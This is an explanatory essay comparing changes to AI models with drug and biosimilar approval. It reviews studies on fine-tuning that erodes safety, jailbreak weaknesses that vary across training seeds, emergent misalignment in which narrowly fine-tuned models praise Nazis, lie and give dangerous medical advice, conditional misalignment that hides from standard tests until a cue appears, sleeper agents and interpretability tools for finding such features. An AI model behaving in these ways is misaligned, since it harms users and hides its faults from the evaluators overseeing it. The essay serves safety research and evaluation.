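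In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two general sets of questions and answers from which they had removed anything about safety. They repeated each run with five random seeds (starting numbers that determine the random choices in training) and saved 150 versions. They gave each version 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

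Every combination of model and data produced a model substantially more harmful than the original. Harmfulness also varied with the random seed, a detail no developer would expect to affect safety. After four passes through one dataset, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled between 73 and 82 percent of the requests, depending on the seed. A company that tested one version therefore couldn't assume that another from the same procedure would have a fulfillment rate within 5 points of it.

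The rise in harmfulness seems to come from the new content rather than from further training itself. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own answers to the same questions, harmfulness rose much less. This suggests that developers could limit the damage by keeping new training data close to what a model already produces, but that is hard when the aim is to teach it something new.

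### A new run of the same recipe

Retraining an AI model from scratch with the same data and methods but a different random seed is similar to making a biologic by putting the same gene into a new cell line. The gene fixes the protein's amino acid sequence, so a laboratory can compare the proteins from the old and new cell lines position by position. Two training runs share no such fixed structure. They usually start from different random weights, and a weight in one model has no particular counterpart in the other.

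Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, pretrained three models on each of 25 mixtures of training data. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The researchers then made two versions of each of the 75 models by running the same safety training with different random seeds, which produced 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

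Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly the same weaknesses. Their failure rates across prompts had a correlation of 0.984 after an adjustment for sampling noise, so one model's rates could predict about 97 percent of the variation in the other's. For models from different pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811, which reduced that share to about 66 percent. When the data also differed, the correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.779.

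Even repeating a run with the same seed did not reproduce the model. The original and two such reruns had an average correlation of 0.844, far closer to the figure for different seeds than to 0.984. The reruns differed from each other only because of small variations in how the hardware did the arithmetic. Those variations rarely change whether a finished model refuses a question, but over a whole pretraining run they can accumulate and give the model different weaknesses.

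The type of jailbreak that worked best on one model was also the best on another 67 percent of the time when only the safety training used a new random seed, but 27 percent of the time when the pretraining used a new seed. In a safety assessment, two models could therefore fail equally often on average but on different prompts. An equivalence test that compared only their averages would pass the new model, even though an attacker would need to find only the prompts that work on it.

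The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, and larger ones might be more consistent. The result held at three sizes, from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, but the correlation didn't rise steadily with size. Changing the seed in later training can also affect how a model behaves. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) compared small models fine-tuned by the same recipe with different seeds, and its measure of lost abstentions (cases where a model no longer declines to answer) ranged from 1.7 to 22.9 percent.

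### A new generation

A new generation of an AI model may have new data, a new architecture, more weights and different safety training. The closest comparison is a new drug in an existing class, which needs its own trials. Even drugs with the same target can have different effects, as infliximab and etanercept do in Crohn's disease, but doctors know the target. Researchers usually can't identify a shared mechanism behind safe behavior in two generations of an AI model, and Chang's results suggest that shared data and safety training don't guarantee one.

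Outsiders can't run a controlled experiment on frontier models, because only the developer knows everything that changed, but they can compare how successive models behave. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) tested when AI agents would intervene in public forums. Without a policy to follow, GPT-5.4 took no action in 12.6 percent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 40.5 percent. Staying out of a forum argument isn't the same as refusing a dangerous request, and neither rate is obviously safer. Still, the 28-point gap shows how much a simple tendency can change between two consecutive OpenAI flagships.

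| Change | Closest drug counterpart | Where the likeness fails | Result of one experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights on another service | Ordinary generic | Hosts can add filters and instructions, and no single measurement covers them | Kadadekar: batching changed about 0.16% of results after checking by hand |
| Quantization | Biologic after a manufacturing change | Nobody can rank the weights by their importance to safety | Kaya: compliance with jailbreaks fell 10.3 points in one model, with no significant change in two |
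| Fine-tuning | Chemically modified drug | The change can affect unrelated behavior | Fraser and colleagues: harmfulness rose in every case, even with harmless data |
| Same recipe, new seed | Same protein from a new cell line | The two models have no fixed structure in common | Chang and colleagues: correlation of weaknesses was 0.811, against 0.984 within one pretraining run |
| New generation | New drug in the same class | Drugs in a class share a known target | *Toward Agentic Governance*: inaction rose from 12.6% to 40.5% |

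### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can change how it behaves on a wide range of other topics. They trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws, without warning the user. The training data contained nothing about politics, medicine or history, yet the resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in response to ordinary questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

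The reason for the flawed code mattered. The original tests found no broad misalignment in models trained on a comparison dataset in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. One interpretation is that a model trained to sabotage unsuspecting users learns to play a malicious character, and so behaves badly on other subjects too.

Later studies found the same effect with other training data, such as incorrect advice. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the effect also occurs in models that have had no safety training, and it tends to increase with model size. Three of the six studies the survey compares describe the effect as starting abruptly during training. A developer that tests a model shortly before that point could get a clean result and have little warning that a little more training would produce the effect.

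This is a serious problem for approval by comparison, which relies on small changes having small effects. A developer might describe fine-tuning on insecure code as a small change because it covers one narrow task, but it affects the model's behavior on subjects far from that task. Not every change is like this. In Kaya's experiment, behavior changed roughly in proportion to the rounding errors. But it is difficult to know beforehand which kind of change one is making.

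### Attempts to prevent or reverse it

To remedy this, developers can mix harmful training data with a larger amount of good data, train the model on good data afterwards, or use inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behavior acceptable, such as a statement that cheating on coding tasks is allowed. The model is meant to learn that it was following an instruction, rather than that it should cheat in general. Anthropic has used this method to train its own models.

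Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that all three remedies can work on the usual tests but leave the problem in place. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and good conversations. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 percent.

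The researchers then asked the same questions and told the models to format their answers as Python code. This format was unrelated to the questions but resembled the training data. When insecure code made up only 20 percent of the training mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 gave them 31.2 percent of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and the other 80 percent of the recipes were safe. The trained model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. It did as well as the original GPT-4o on a general test of truthfulness.

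Training on good data afterwards had a similar weakness. After as many as 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation, models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained hints of code. With inoculation prompting, the inoculating instruction could bring the misbehavior back, as could harmless instructions of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning.

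These remedies still often remove the misbehavior from ordinary conversation and make it less common even when the cue is present. With inoculation prompting, less misbehavior remained when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included written reasoning, both of which are closer to how companies train frontier models. The experiments used far more concentrated bad data than a careful developer would knowingly include, so they don't show how common hidden misalignment is in commercial models.

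But they show how a comparison can go wrong. A repaired model would look equivalent to the original on the standard questions, and adding more questions of the same kind would only make that result more convincing. The cues came from the training data, so a developer that knows its data can write tests that resemble it. An outside evaluator who sees only the finished model has much less idea what to test for.

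### Looking for the mechanism inside a model

Biologists can take a protein apart to explain why two versions differ. The nearest equivalent for AI is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. AI researchers have one large advantage over biologists, because they can record every number in a model's calculation, change any of them and run the same prompt again.

Refusal is one of the best-studied behaviors. Researchers record a model's internal signals while it reads harmful requests and harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a "refusal direction". Pushing the signals along this direction makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less, which is good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals.

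Measuring the refusal direction has not been a reliable test of whether refusal survives a change to the model. In Kadadekar's quantization study, the refusal directions of the compressed models had a similarity above 0.97 to the originals', where 1 means identical, even in models that had stopped refusing many harmful requests. Kaya instead measured how far quantization pushed a model's signals along the refusal direction, and found a shift both in copies whose behavior changed and in copies whose behavior didn't.

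*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) moved blocks of weights from models with safety training into versions without it. Most of the ability to refuse came with the layers that process each word's signal separately, and much less came with the attention layers, which carry information between words. But the effect of moving several blocks was not the sum of their separate effects, and adding another block from the safe model could make the resulting model refuse harmful requests less often. This makes it hard to test and rank a model's parts one at a time, whereas a biosimilar maker can often do this with quality attributes.

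### Model diffing

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) argues for model diffing, a set of methods for finding differences between models' internal signals, on the grounds that comparing two models may be easier than fully explaining either one. One common tool is a crosscoder, a small network that represents both models' signals with a single list of features. A feature is a recurring pattern in the signals that might appear, for example, when a model processes French text or a request for medical advice.

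The method works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers run the same large collection of text through models A and B and record the internal signals of both.
2. They train the crosscoder to reconstruct both sets of signals from the shared list, using only a few features for each piece of text.
3. They compare how strongly each feature contributes to the two models.
4. They read the texts that activate the features that differ, and work out what those features represent.
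5. They strengthen or weaken a feature inside the model to see whether its behavior changes.

For a piece of text *x*, let *s*ᵢ(*x*) be how active feature *i* is. Each feature has one pattern in model A, *u*ᵢ, and another in model B, *v*ᵢ. The crosscoder looks for values that make

signals of A ≈ Σ *s*ᵢ(*x*) *u*ᵢ  and  signals of B ≈ Σ *s*ᵢ(*x*) *v*ᵢ

The sizes of the two patterns then give a score, |*v*ᵢ| / (|*u*ᵢ| + |*v*ᵢ|). If both have size 2, the score is 0.5 and the models share the feature. If the sizes are 0 and 2, the score is 1 and only model B has it.

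Model diffing has helped to explain emergent misalignment. Researchers used a related tool, which finds features using a single model's signals, to compare models before and after narrow fine-tuning. They found a feature they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment. Biosimilar makers do something similar when they remove extra lysines from an antibody to see whether a difference disappears. Researchers have also used model diffing on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave badly when a particular cue appears.

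Most of this work compared a model with its own fine-tuned version. The 2026 crosscoder study extended the method to models with different architectures, which a developer would need to compare generations of its models. It also modified the crosscoder to better detect features that only one model has.

A crosscoder can still miss important differences. Its reconstruction is approximate, and it can't show differences in whatever the reconstruction leaves out. It also finds only features that the chosen texts activate. If none of the texts mention fishing, it may never find a feature that makes a model malicious on fishing trips. Not every difference is dangerous, so someone still has to find out what each new feature does.

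*Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes a more targeted comparison of how models recognize danger. It uses a J-lens, a readout of internal signals, to show which aspect of a dangerous scenario a model represents differently, and in which layers. The protocol compares models at different levels of quantization but could in principle apply to any change in the weights. Such a readout could replace tests of behavior only if it also predicted when a model will act differently, because a model might recognize a danger and help anyway.

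### How close this comes to EMA's standard

Before EMA waives a biosimilar's efficacy trial, it expects a known mechanism and sensitive tests. AI researchers can meet parts of this standard for particular behaviors. For example, they can change a model's refusals or emergent misalignment by altering its internal signals, which is evidence about mechanism. But they lack a validated list of internal properties that a developer could match between two models and then expect both to be safe on untested prompts. For now, a frontier model is more like the cell-based products for which EMA still expects trials, because nobody knows which of its many measurable properties matter.

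Researchers who expect the gap to close have good arguments. Anyone who has a model's weights can inspect its entire internal calculation, while researchers can only partly observe a drug's effects in a patient. Experiments on models are also quick and repeatable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's signals before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), judging by its title, makes a similar claim about when suppressed behavior will return.

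Enoxaparin is a precedent because better measurements let the FDA approve a copy that Sanofi had said would need clinical trials. But enoxaparin has one main effect, preventing blood clots, which laboratories could already test. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and no comparable test exists for many of the possible harms.

Quantization would be a sensible place to test whether internal measurements can predict behavior. A developer has the weights from before and after quantization, knows exactly how they differ, and can easily make hundreds of altered copies. It could choose a set of internal measurements, use them to predict which copies will refuse less often, and publish the predictions before anyone tests the copies' behavior. One such measurement, the refusal direction, has already failed a simpler version of this test. If predictions from other measurements kept succeeding on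 new models and new kinds of prompt, regulators would have a reason to accept those measurements in place of some behavioral tests.
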